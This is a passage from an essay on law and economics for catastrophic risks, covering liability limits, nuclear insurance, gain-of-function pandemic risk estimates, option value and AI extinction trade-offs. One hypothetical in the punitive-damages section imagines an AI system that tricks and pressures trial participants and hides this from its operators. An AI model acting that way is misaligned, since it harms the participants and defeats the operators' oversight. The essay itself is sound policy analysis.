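The firm, however, can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million a year, and halving the risk would save it $5 million. Spending $100 million to do so would not be worthwhile for its shareholders, even if the courts work perfectly, every victim sues and the managers know the exact odds.

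Shavell (1986) gives the general form in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *L* the loss. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*. If the firm's assets, *y*, are smaller than *L*, a firm concerned only with its expected cost will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead, and will therefore take too little care, or none if *y* is small enough.

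The firm may also be wrong to run the plant at all. If the plant earns $300 million a year, it is very profitable for an owner who expects to pay $10 million in damages, but a heavy loss for society if the expected harm is $1 billion. Shavell's own example was a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

If the firm must pay for any accident, halving the risk saves it one two-thousandth of its assets each year, so it would need $200 billion in assets to break even on spending $100 million on the precaution. If it must pay only when it has been careless, and the courts treat this precaution as part of reasonable care, buying it removes the firm's liability entirely, so $100 billion is enough. Shavell proved the general version of this result, that a rule based on carelessness gives poorer firms a stronger incentive to take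 precautions than a rule that makes them pay for any accident. Neither rule would give a firm worth $10 billion enough reason to buy this precaution.

The prospect of bankruptcy can also give a firm some incentive to spend on safety, because money it doesn't spend may go to creditors anyway. Trout reports this argument, by the economist T. Randolph Beard, but the effect is small when accidents are rare. If the odds of an accident are 1 in 1,000, it reduces the effective cost of safety spending by about a tenth of one per cent.

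The example leaves out real managers' consciences and their wish to keep their jobs. Still, Trout cites strong evidence from environmental cases that firms take more risk when they can't pay for the damage. A large company can also make itself judgment-proof by putting its most dangerous operations into a subsidiary that owns very little.

A regulator can order the firm to spend the $100 million on the precaution, however little the firm would lose in an accident. This power is probably the best economic argument for controlling catastrophic technologies in advance. The argument assumes that the regulator knows roughly what the precaution costs and achieves. Shavell did not favor relying on regulation everywhere because regulators may lack that knowledge.

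### Strict liability for dangerous activities

American accident law usually requires proof of negligence, but for a few activities courts apply strict liability, which makes the defendant liable however careful it was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and the leading advocate of using lawsuits to control advanced AI, gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*.

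Under negligence law, a careful dynamiter's neighbours bear the cost of any harm that reasonable care does not prevent. He has no reason to consider using a drill instead, because courts examine how carefully he blasts and pay little attention to whether he should be blasting at all. Strict liability makes him pay for the remaining harm, so he will blast only when it is worthwhile after counting the damage to his neighbours. Strict liability also answers Fletcher's complaint about one-sided risks.

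To qualify for strict liability, an activity must be highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must be uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts the first test but criticises the second because it exempts hunting, construction and natural gas transmission, however dangerous they are. Fletcher's idea that people who all impose the same danger on one another have less to complain about partly supports the second test. It works for driving but not for gas pipelines, since the people who live beside them rarely own pipelines themselves.

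Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability also gives developers of new technologies a reason to invent better safety practices, because they must pay for every accident. A negligence rule requires them only to follow established practices. Strict liability also saves courts from having to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. But these advantages depend on the developer being able to pay, which the firm worth $10 billion can't do.

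### The Price-Anderson scheme

In 1957, Congress faced two problems: reactor owners might be unable to pay for the harm an accident caused, and private companies were reluctant to build reactors that might ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act combined a form of strict liability with compulsory insurance and a cap on liability. After a severe release of radiation, the plant's owner must give up most of its legal defences. The owner also takes on all the liability, so victims don't have to work out whether the utility or a parts supplier was at fault.

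Each site with a large power reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If the damage from an accident exceeds that, the owners of all such reactors in the country contribute equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the insurance and contributions come to $15.5 billion. A 5 per cent surcharge can raise this to about $16.3 billion, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives as the cap on the industry's liability for one incident. The cap changes with inflation and the number of reactors. The government's authority to cover new reactors runs to the end of 2065.

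Beyond the cap, victims depend on Congress, which has promised to consider further relief. The act doesn't specify where the money would come from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which recommends a similar structure for AI, describes the government as a third layer of insurance, but that is more definite than what the law provides. Compensation could also be slow. The owners' combined contributions are limited to about $2.3 billion a year, so the second layer would take more than six years to pay out in full.

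The scheme worked well in its one big test, the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unused money, which some did. Insurers later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, they paid a total of about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The litigation, however, lasted until 2003. No American accident has yet drawn on the second layer of coverage.

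The damage from a nuclear accident could far exceed the limits on liability. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, leaving Congress or the victims to pay nearly half the cost. European cover is lower still. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the minimum layers under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability: €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

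Critics call the cap a subsidy, with some justification, because the industry doesn't pay for its worst possible accidents. But the cap should be judged against what victims could collect without the act, and an uncapped claim against a bankrupt utility may be worth less than a capped claim on a $16.3 billion pool. The criticism is harder to answer for the smallest reactors. Those under 100 megawatts don't join the second layer, and their liability stops at $560 million. Private insurance has to cover at most $74 million of that, and the federal government pays the rest.

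The scheme spreads the cost of an accident across all reactor owners, which weakens each owner's incentive to prevent one. If an accident used up the whole fund, the owner of the reactor would contribute about $166 million, or 1 per cent of the fund, the same as the owner of a reactor on the other side of the country. Even a judgment-proof firm has a stronger incentive than that, although the reactor's owner would also lose its plant. But every other owner also has $166 million at stake, and so has a reason to monitor the others' safety. Trout describes how the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and shares what it finds. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two top executives lost their jobs.

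The Price-Anderson Act has always operated alongside licensing. A reactor owner can't skip the safety analysis by buying more insurance, so we can't learn from the American experience whether insurance would be enough without licensing.

### Compulsory insurance as a substitute

Some writers think that insurers could do much of the regulator's work. An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has reason to inspect the plant, charge careless owners more and refuse to cover the worst of them. But a firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause won't buy enough insurance voluntarily, so the law has to require it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses that the victim would otherwise bear.

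Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful if insurers can't, since an insured firm no longer pays for the harm its carelessness causes. An insurer can easily check that a reactor has a backup pump, but may find it much harder to judge how well the night shift would cope if the pump failed. Such requirements can also shut out small firms whose activities would have been worthwhile.

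Trout is more optimistic about insurance for catastrophes. Nuclear insurers employ specialist engineers who inspect plants regularly, and because American insurers pool their nuclear liability cover, they don't have to compete by being lenient with customers. He also cites economist Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But he says that insurance can't fully replace regulation, and that insurers "will never replace the police", because nobody can buy cover for harm they cause on purpose.

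The amount of insurance available is also limited. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bound on the maximum possible loss among the classical conditions for an insurable risk. Trout puts the most that any company can buy at about $20 billion. In the worked example, suppose the firm added $20 billion of insurance to its own $10 billion, and the insurer priced the cover perfectly. Halving the risk would then save the firm $15 million instead of $5 million, but the precaution would still cost $100 million. Insurers couldn't close the gap by offering more cover, because all American property and casualty insurers together have only about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, roughly the cost of the accident in the example.

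Compulsory insurance also works partly like licensing. Under Weil's version, an AI developer can't deploy its system unless it persuades an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough capital. He admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid". The developer still needs permission in advance, but from an underwriter instead of an official. That may be an improvement if underwriters know more than officials, but it does less to secure the neighbours' consent, because an underwriter answers to shareholders and the neighbours have no say in choosing the underwriter.

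### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal is meant to get around the limits of both bankruptcy and insurance. A court cannot collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the defendant or destroys the court itself. But a dangerous system may first cause a smaller harm that its owner can afford to pay for. Weil would have the jury in that case charge the owner for the catastrophe that could have happened, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation.

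He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that tricks and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

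American law doesn't yet support Weil's proposal to base punitive damages on harm that didn't happen. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil says in a summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that there is no precedent for using them this way. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow such awards.

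A company deciding whether to deploy a system will also discount a possible award by the chance that a near miss happens and leads to a successful lawsuit. If that chance is one in ten, a $2 billion award counts for only $200 million. The jury would have to award $20 billion to restore the full incentive, and the defendant may again be unable to pay. The firm worth $10 billion creates $1 billion of expected harm every year, so even if each near miss cost it everything it owned, it would have to expect one about every ten years for its expected liability to match that harm. By comparison, the United States has had one accident on the scale of Three Mile Island in nearly seventy years of commercial nuclear power.

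Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such warnings are rare. He also worries that companies might learn to prevent the embarrassing small failures without reducing the chance of the large one. He would leave some dangers, including theft by foreign governments and racing between AI companies, to other policies.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries' estimates would be erratic, and that a company might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good engineers. Weil's strong reply to the first objection is that regulators must also guess how large the risk is, and must do so before the system has failed, with less evidence than a jury would have. But that reply doesn't help when the first failure is catastrophic.

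Trout would rather have the government charge developers a fee before they train a powerful AI model. The fee would be based on the expected cost of the disasters the model might cause, and the government would survey experts to estimate the odds. Reactor owners once paid an indemnity fee under the nuclear scheme, but it was based on a plant's maximum power output, so careful operators paid as much as careless ones. A fee based on risk would solve the judgment-proof problem, because the firm would pay every year whether or not anything went wrong. At odds of 1 in 1,000, the firm in the example would owe $1 billion a year, and it would spend $100 million to halve the bill. If the experts put the odds at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million and halving it would save only $50 million, so the firm would leave the plant as it was.

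## Losses that are very large or cannot be undone

Under Trout's fee, a firm with a small yearly chance of causing a disaster could owe $1 billion a year, the same as a firm certain to do $1 billion of harm every year. Many people think the rare disaster deserves stricter control than the steady loss, although the average yearly harm is the same. They usually give some mixture of three reasons: the disaster is huge, nobody can reverse it, and it leaves nobody able to learn from it.

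The size of a loss is separate from whether it can be undone. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, but the world's population was growing again within a few years. A death in a house fire is permanent, but it is a small loss for a country, and fire investigators can learn from it. Human extinction would be both huge and permanent, and no one would be left to learn from it. Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, list definitions of a global catastrophe with thresholds ranging from 10,000 deaths to the death of a quarter of humanity. They add that scholars often single out extinction and the permanent decline of civilisation, which would also deprive future generations of the chance to exist.

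### Expected deaths from a laboratory

The usual measure of a risk's size is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A dispute over influenza research shows how people calculate it and how much the result depends on the inputs.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, went to court over the Dutch export licence for his bird flu manuscripts. His team had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause with a rough calculation in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*.

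Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories working with listed pathogens reported four staff infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Dividing that by 2,044 laboratory-years of work gives a rate of about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. The true rate at level 3 was probably higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years also included laboratories at other levels.

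The estimate also depends on the chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak that nobody could contain. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler and colleagues, 2013) used a simulation to put that chance at about 10 to 20 per cent, and simpler models gave 5 to 60 per cent. Multiplying the wider range by 0.2 per cent, the yearly chance that a worker is infected at one laboratory, gives a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic in one year.

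Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, which was about 7 billion in 2014. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1 and 60 per cent of the people it infected. The upper figure is roughly the death rate among recorded human cases of H5N1. These inputs give 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (The article prints 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a slip, since the article's final result fits 17 million.) Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied deaths by the chance of a pandemic and estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

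Nearly every laboratory-year would pass without a death, and the average comes from the rare years in which many people die. If a life is valued at $10 million, a typical figure in American policy, even the low estimate of 2,000 deaths amounts to a cost of $20 billion a year for each laboratory, which is more than almost any research is worth.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same accident reports but reached a very different answer for his own laboratory, where ten people had access.

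| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Staff infections | 0.2% per laboratory-year | Under 0.014% a year for ten workers, since none of the reported infections was viral |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | No adjustment | Divides by 10 |
| Vaccinating staff | No adjustment | Divides by about 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | Divides by 5 |
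| Chance that an infection spreads widely | 5–60% | 5–60%, divided by 100 because treated staff shed less virus, by 100 for quarantine and by 2 for a virus that spreads less well |
| Resulting chance of an outbreak | 0.01–0.1% a year | Less than once in 33 billion years |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 24–38% of people infected, 1–60% of them die | Calls these rates unrealistic but gives no others |

*Gain-of-Function Research* quotes the observation that 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe. If the research caused a pandemic on average once in 33 billion years, even one that killed 1.6 billion people would mean an expected loss of about 0.05 deaths a year, a small loss to accept for useful research. Supporters and opponents could therefore agree completely about how bad a pandemic would be and still disagree about whether to allow the work.

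At the upper end, Fouchier's odds differ from Lipsitch and Inglesby's by a factor of more than 30 million. Fouchier is right that a well-run laboratory should get credit for its precautions, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed several of these as reasons their own figures might be too high. But three of his divisors, the 10 and the two 100s, account for a factor of 100,000. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the 10 "arbitrary" and estimated that vaccines and drugs reduce the risk by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. They also accused him of counting some protections twice, because many of the workers in the accident reports had already had vaccines and prompt treatment. And after a given number of years without an infection, the true rate could still be as high as three infections in that number of years, at the usual level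 of confidence.

The multiplication is valid only if each safeguard works whether or not the others have failed, and one unnoticed infection would defeat both the antiviral drugs and the quarantine. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, even a strict quarantine could reduce the spread by a factor of ten at most. Staff can also mistakenly move a pathogen to another laboratory, where the first laboratory's safety cabinets don't protect the people handling it. In three incidents that came to light in 2014, workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention moved anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or a contaminated influenza sample out of high containment because they wrongly thought the material was safe.

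Klotz (2015) thought it highly unlikely that all 30 laboratories in the field were as careful as Fouchier's. Fouchier (2015) answered in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* that Klotz had given no scientific basis for adjusting the numbers. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a separate assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the chance of a pandemic from accidents in such research at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year for the whole United States. This range is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's odds than to Fouchier's.

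Their highest figure is hard to believe too, since it combines the worst value of every input. Recorded cases of H5N1 may leave out mild infections, which would make the virus look deadlier than it is, although Lipsitch and Inglesby found little evidence that many had gone uncounted. American laboratories reported eleven laboratory infections between 2004 and 2010, across all levels of containment, and none killed anyone or spread to anyone else. Even a reader who doubts their calculation has reason to worry, because giving their lowest estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right, and Fouchier's a 99 per cent chance, still yields about 20 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

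Fouchier also argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would undermine the purpose of the experiments, which was to learn which mutations might let bird flu spread between people. If a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous in people, the risk would be a quarter of what they had estimated, but health officials who relied on the experiments would focus on the wrong strain three times out of four. Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought the benefits should be compared with those of spending the same money on other influenza research. This is a fair test because safer projects can also produce unexpected findings.

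Even if people agreed on the odds, they would still have to decide whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of 17 million deaths is as bad as 17,000 certain deaths. With money, a small chance of a very large loss is worse than a certain small loss with the same expected value, because people who lose nearly everything have to give up food rather than just luxuries. The answer is less obvious for deaths, since each victim loses a life either way. But a pandemic on that scale would also fill hospitals and keep workers at home, so people would die of causes that doctors can normally treat.

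### A small risk taken many times

The odds of a disaster at one laboratory in one year are a poor guide to the risk from a whole field of research over decades. If the chance of a disaster is *p* each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year comes to 9.5 per cent over 100 years and 63 per cent over 1,000.

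Adding laboratories raises the risk of a pandemic, just as adding years does. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that even a moderate-sized programme of such experiments would put many lives at risk. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic every year, there would be about a 50 per cent chance of at least one doing so within 50 years. If the annual chance were 0.01 per cent, the 50-year figure would be about 7 per cent.

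Fouchier pointed out that influenza pandemics occur naturally about every 30 years, and concluded that the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. That follows from his own estimate of the laboratory risk, but at Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure, the 14 laboratories together would add an annual risk of 1.4 per cent to a natural risk of about 3 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to house fires, but that isn't a reason to give up cooking, because a country can pay for the damage from thousands of kitchen fires a year out of its income and carry on. Insurers can cover these fires because the total loss is predictable when there are so many. A loss that ends the whole process, which writers on risk call ruin, doesn't average out in this way because nobody is left to benefit from later good years.

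Whether a small risk of ruin is acceptable depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future, because ruin destroys the income of every later year. Suppose a technology raises a society's income by 5 per cent but carries a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin each year. If ruin destroyed only one year's income, the risk would cost 0.1 per cent of income a year. If people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, all the lost years together are worth about 33 years' income, so the risk costs 3.3 per cent and the technology is still worth having. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the lost years are worth 100 years' income, the risk costs 10 per cent, and the society should refuse the technology.

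The cumulative risk also depends on whether the yearly risk stays the same. The figure of 63 per cent assumes that it stays at 0.1 per cent for a thousand years, with no safety improvements from experience. If engineers instead halved the yearly risk every ten years, the first decade would contribute about 1 percentage point, the next half a point, and so on. The total would stay below 2 per cent however long people used the technology.

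### Waiting for information

When a choice is hard to reverse, people may do better to wait, even if they care only about the average outcome. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, using it yields 10 once and then causes a permanent loss of 150.

Adopting the technology now is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 150) = 4. Suppose instead that scientists will find out by the second period whether it is dangerous, at no cost and without anybody using it. People who wait will adopt it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. They give up the first period's benefit but avoid the disaster. The difference of 5 is the option value, the gain from keeping the choice open until they know more.

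An official who asked only whether the expected benefits exceeded the expected costs would approve this technology, because its expected net benefit is 4. Approval passes that test whenever the chance of danger is below 12.5 per cent, but waiting is the better choice whenever the chance is above about 6.7 per cent. Between those figures, the official would approve a technology that is worth having but would be better delayed.

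The case for waiting depends on the loss being permanent as well as large. If people could repair the same damage for 20, adopting now would be worth 17, compared with 9 from waiting. The case for waiting also depends entirely on where the information comes from.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 20 | −140 | 4 |
| Wait, learn the truth for free, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |
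| Wait, learn nothing, then adopt | 10 | −140 | −5 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial at a tenth of full scale, with harm in proportion | 11 | −14 | 8.5 |
| The same trial, but the harm spreads by itself | 11 | −149 | −5 |

If people can learn about the danger only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting. Adopting now is then worth 4, compared with 0 for never adopting and −5 for adopting later without knowing any more. Defenders of free innovation often have this situation in mind, and for many products they are right.

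A small trial is usually better than either. At a tenth of full scale, it yields 1 in the first period, risks a loss of 15, and reveals the truth by the second period. It is worth 8.5, nearly as much as free information. Drug companies test a drug on a few hundred patients before selling it to millions for the same reason. But a trial has to reduce the possible harm along with the benefit. If one escaped virus could infect the world, a small experiment would carry the full risk for a tenth of the gain, and it would be worth less than doing nothing. Research on dangerous pathogens therefore needs containment.

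The American funding pause was an attempt to wait for information while disrupting little research. It affected 18 projects, while the National Institutes of Health had more than 250 active grants on influenza and the relevant coronaviruses. Analysts could use the time to study accident records and human error, but they couldn't find out without experiments whether a virus that nobody had made yet would spread between people.

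Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a technology, such as AI, that can spread through a whole economy. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming.

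In one worked example, people initially put the chance of a disaster at 20 per cent and expect that it would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster they would put the chance at about 8 per cent, and after 40 years at about 3 per cent. If the disaster happened, half of the industries that had adopted the new technology would be unable to switch back, and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

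If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. By their equation, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner where the possible damage is smaller than an industry's output. The safest industries would adopt after roughly 9 years instead of 18, while the most dangerous ones would wait longer.

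Without regulation, firms in the model would adopt the new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen, while allowing other industries to use it. Existing law similarly requires a licence for a nuclear reactor but not for a toaster.

The main weakness of the model is its assumption that people learn at the same speed however much they use the technology, as in the second row of the table. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this, but argue that people may recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also accept that learning from use could justify early trials in a few industries. Given this assumption and such uncertain inputs, the figures of 40 and 60 years are better evidence that caution can make sense than of how long it should last.

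### Learning from accidents

Aviation shows how well people can learn from using a technology. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Investigators raised wreckage from the Mediterranean, put the fuselage of another Comet in a tank of water, and pressurised it repeatedly until metal fatigue tore it open. Aircraft designers have guarded against that kind of failure ever since.

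Learning of this kind is possible because a crash kills at most a few hundred people and leaves the rest of the industry intact. Wreckage and flight recorders usually reveal the cause, and a repair that works on one aircraft works on all others of the same model. Aviation is the best example of Wildavsky's trial and error, although the learning can be slow. The Federal Aviation Administration did not ground the 737 MAX after its first crash, in October 2018, and a second crash followed less than five months later.

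Laboratory accidents are hard to learn from. Lipsitch and Inglesby quote a biosafety review that found investigators could not identify a direct cause of most laboratory infections. The cause of even a worldwide outbreak can remain uncertain. Some scientists blame a laboratory accident for the 1977 influenza epidemic, but researchers were also testing influenza strains on people at the time, and Fouchier writes that "we do not know what happened in 1977". A pandemic could kill millions of people without scientists learning which practice to change.

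Smaller failures provide some of the missing evidence. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. These include SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, which killed few people but showed that a virus can escape from a laboratory. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island provided similar evidence about nuclear power, and later that year the American industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, its safety inspection body.

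Society can therefore learn from a reactor accident and try again, and the same is mostly true of laboratory accidents. Strict control of both has to be justified by how much harm an accident would do and how long the contamination or the new virus would last. Only a disaster that destroyed civilisation, or left it unable to recover, would remove any chance to learn from it.

### When waiting does the harm

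In the option-value example, waiting means losing only one period's benefit, but some of that benefit may be lives. If a new medicine would save 10,000 people a year, a year's delay means 10,000 deaths, which are as irreversible as deaths in an accident. Anyone whose argument relies on irreversible loss has to count these deaths too.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones takes up the most extreme version of this choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which considers when people should accept some risk of extinction in return for the growth that advanced AI might bring. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), sets out the calculations.

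In the simpler of the two models in Charles Jones's paper "The A.I. Dilemma", AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money. Jones shows that they should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, here ten.

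In Jones's model, how long people should run an AI that might cause extinction depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists often assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If so, people should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, and they will be 55 times richer if they survive. If wellbeing instead levels off towards a ceiling, as it does when Jones sets his measure of risk aversion at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 per cent richer at a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not start on either assumption. Jones describes these yearly risks as "completely made up", so the results are useful mainly for showing how much the answer changes with the assumptions.

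In the second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the technology. With risk aversion of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in exchange for 10 per cent growth. Even infinite wealth would raise the limit only to 7.1 per cent, because wellbeing has a ceiling. But if AI also halved the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, the limit for 10 per cent growth would rise to 29 per cent. Longer lives can justify a larger risk than wealth can, because extra money is worth less and less to people who already have plenty, while extra years of life keep their value.

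That is a serious argument against the view that caution is always the safe choice. It is much stronger against a ban than against a delay, because Jones compares adopting the technology with never having it. Suppose AI would halve the death rate. A one-year delay would then mean about 40 million more deaths worldwide, or 0.5 per cent of the people alive. Counting only people alive today, and leaving aside the growth they would miss, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. A ten-year delay would need to reduce it by about five points. Jones himself notes that it may be best to delay while safety research lowers the risk.

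People who also care about future generations have a stronger reason to wait. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that their view could lower the acceptable risk. In his model, however, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90 per cent if AI lengthens lives, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. But later generations would lose almost nothing from a ten-year delay, since they would still get those longer lives, while they would lose everything if humanity went extinct.

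All of this assumes that the delay is temporary. A temporary rule can stay in force after the reason for it has gone if officials get used to it, companies that already hold licences defend it, and researchers leave for other fields. Winter and Bullock warn that governments acting too early may make badly designed rules hard to change. If a pause becomes a permanent ban, people lose the technology for good and Jones's higher limits become relevant again. Lipsitch and Inglesby tied the influenza pause to the completion of a proper risk assessment, and expected that some of the experiments might then resume.

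## Precaution when the odds are unknown

Expected loss and option value help only someone who can put a probability on the danger. Fouchier and his critics could at least start from accident records. An unbuilt technology has no such records, and Jones had to assume the extinction odds in his model. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk, where people know the odds or can measure them, as with dice or house fires, and uncertainty, where they can't.

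Most real cases fall in between. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, describes a spectrum with a coin toss at one end. An insurer's estimate of the risk of a car accident might vary by 20 per cent depending on which past drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political upheavals are harder to estimate because analysts disagree about which earlier events resemble them. Human extinction from AI is at the far end because nothing like it has happened.

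The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dangers whose odds cannot be calculated. Some unprecedented events do have calculable odds. No one has seen an asteroid wreck a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the chance of it from the thousands of small impacts they have recorded, because larger asteroids arrive less often than smaller ones in a regular enough way to extrapolate.

### Rio and Wingspread

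The precautionary principle goes back at least to German environmental law of the 1970s. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. It states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states must not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

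This rule removes only one excuse for doing nothing. A government can still decline to act because the danger is minor or every remedy costs too much. The rule also doesn't specify who has to prove what.

In January 1998 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger principle. The Science & Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. The activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

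The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that such rules share a structure. Each has a harm condition (how bad the possible outcome must be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence is needed that the activity could cause it) and a remedy. Under Rio, the harm must be serious or irreversible, the evidence can fall short of full certainty, and the remedy is any cost-effective measure that would help. Under Wingspread, any harm to health or the environment is enough. One participant, whose summary appears in IATP's *The Precautionary Principle*, thought a "reasonable suspicion" was sufficient evidence. The remedy includes putting the burden of proof on the activity's proponent, which in practice can block the activity until the proponent meets it.

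Small changes in the wording of the precautionary principle matter a good deal. The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) repeats most of the Rio Declaration's sentence but leaves out "cost-effective", and it requires the proponent to prove "the harmlessness of the activity". Read literally, that requirement would keep even ordinary products such as toasters off the market, because none can be proved harmless.

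American drug law is close to the Wingspread Statement in one respect, because the Food and Drug Administration can refuse a drug for lack of information alone. Companies still develop new medicines because they can get the information from trials, which put far fewer people at risk than selling the drug would. The same burden is much harsher for a technology whose only real test is its release.

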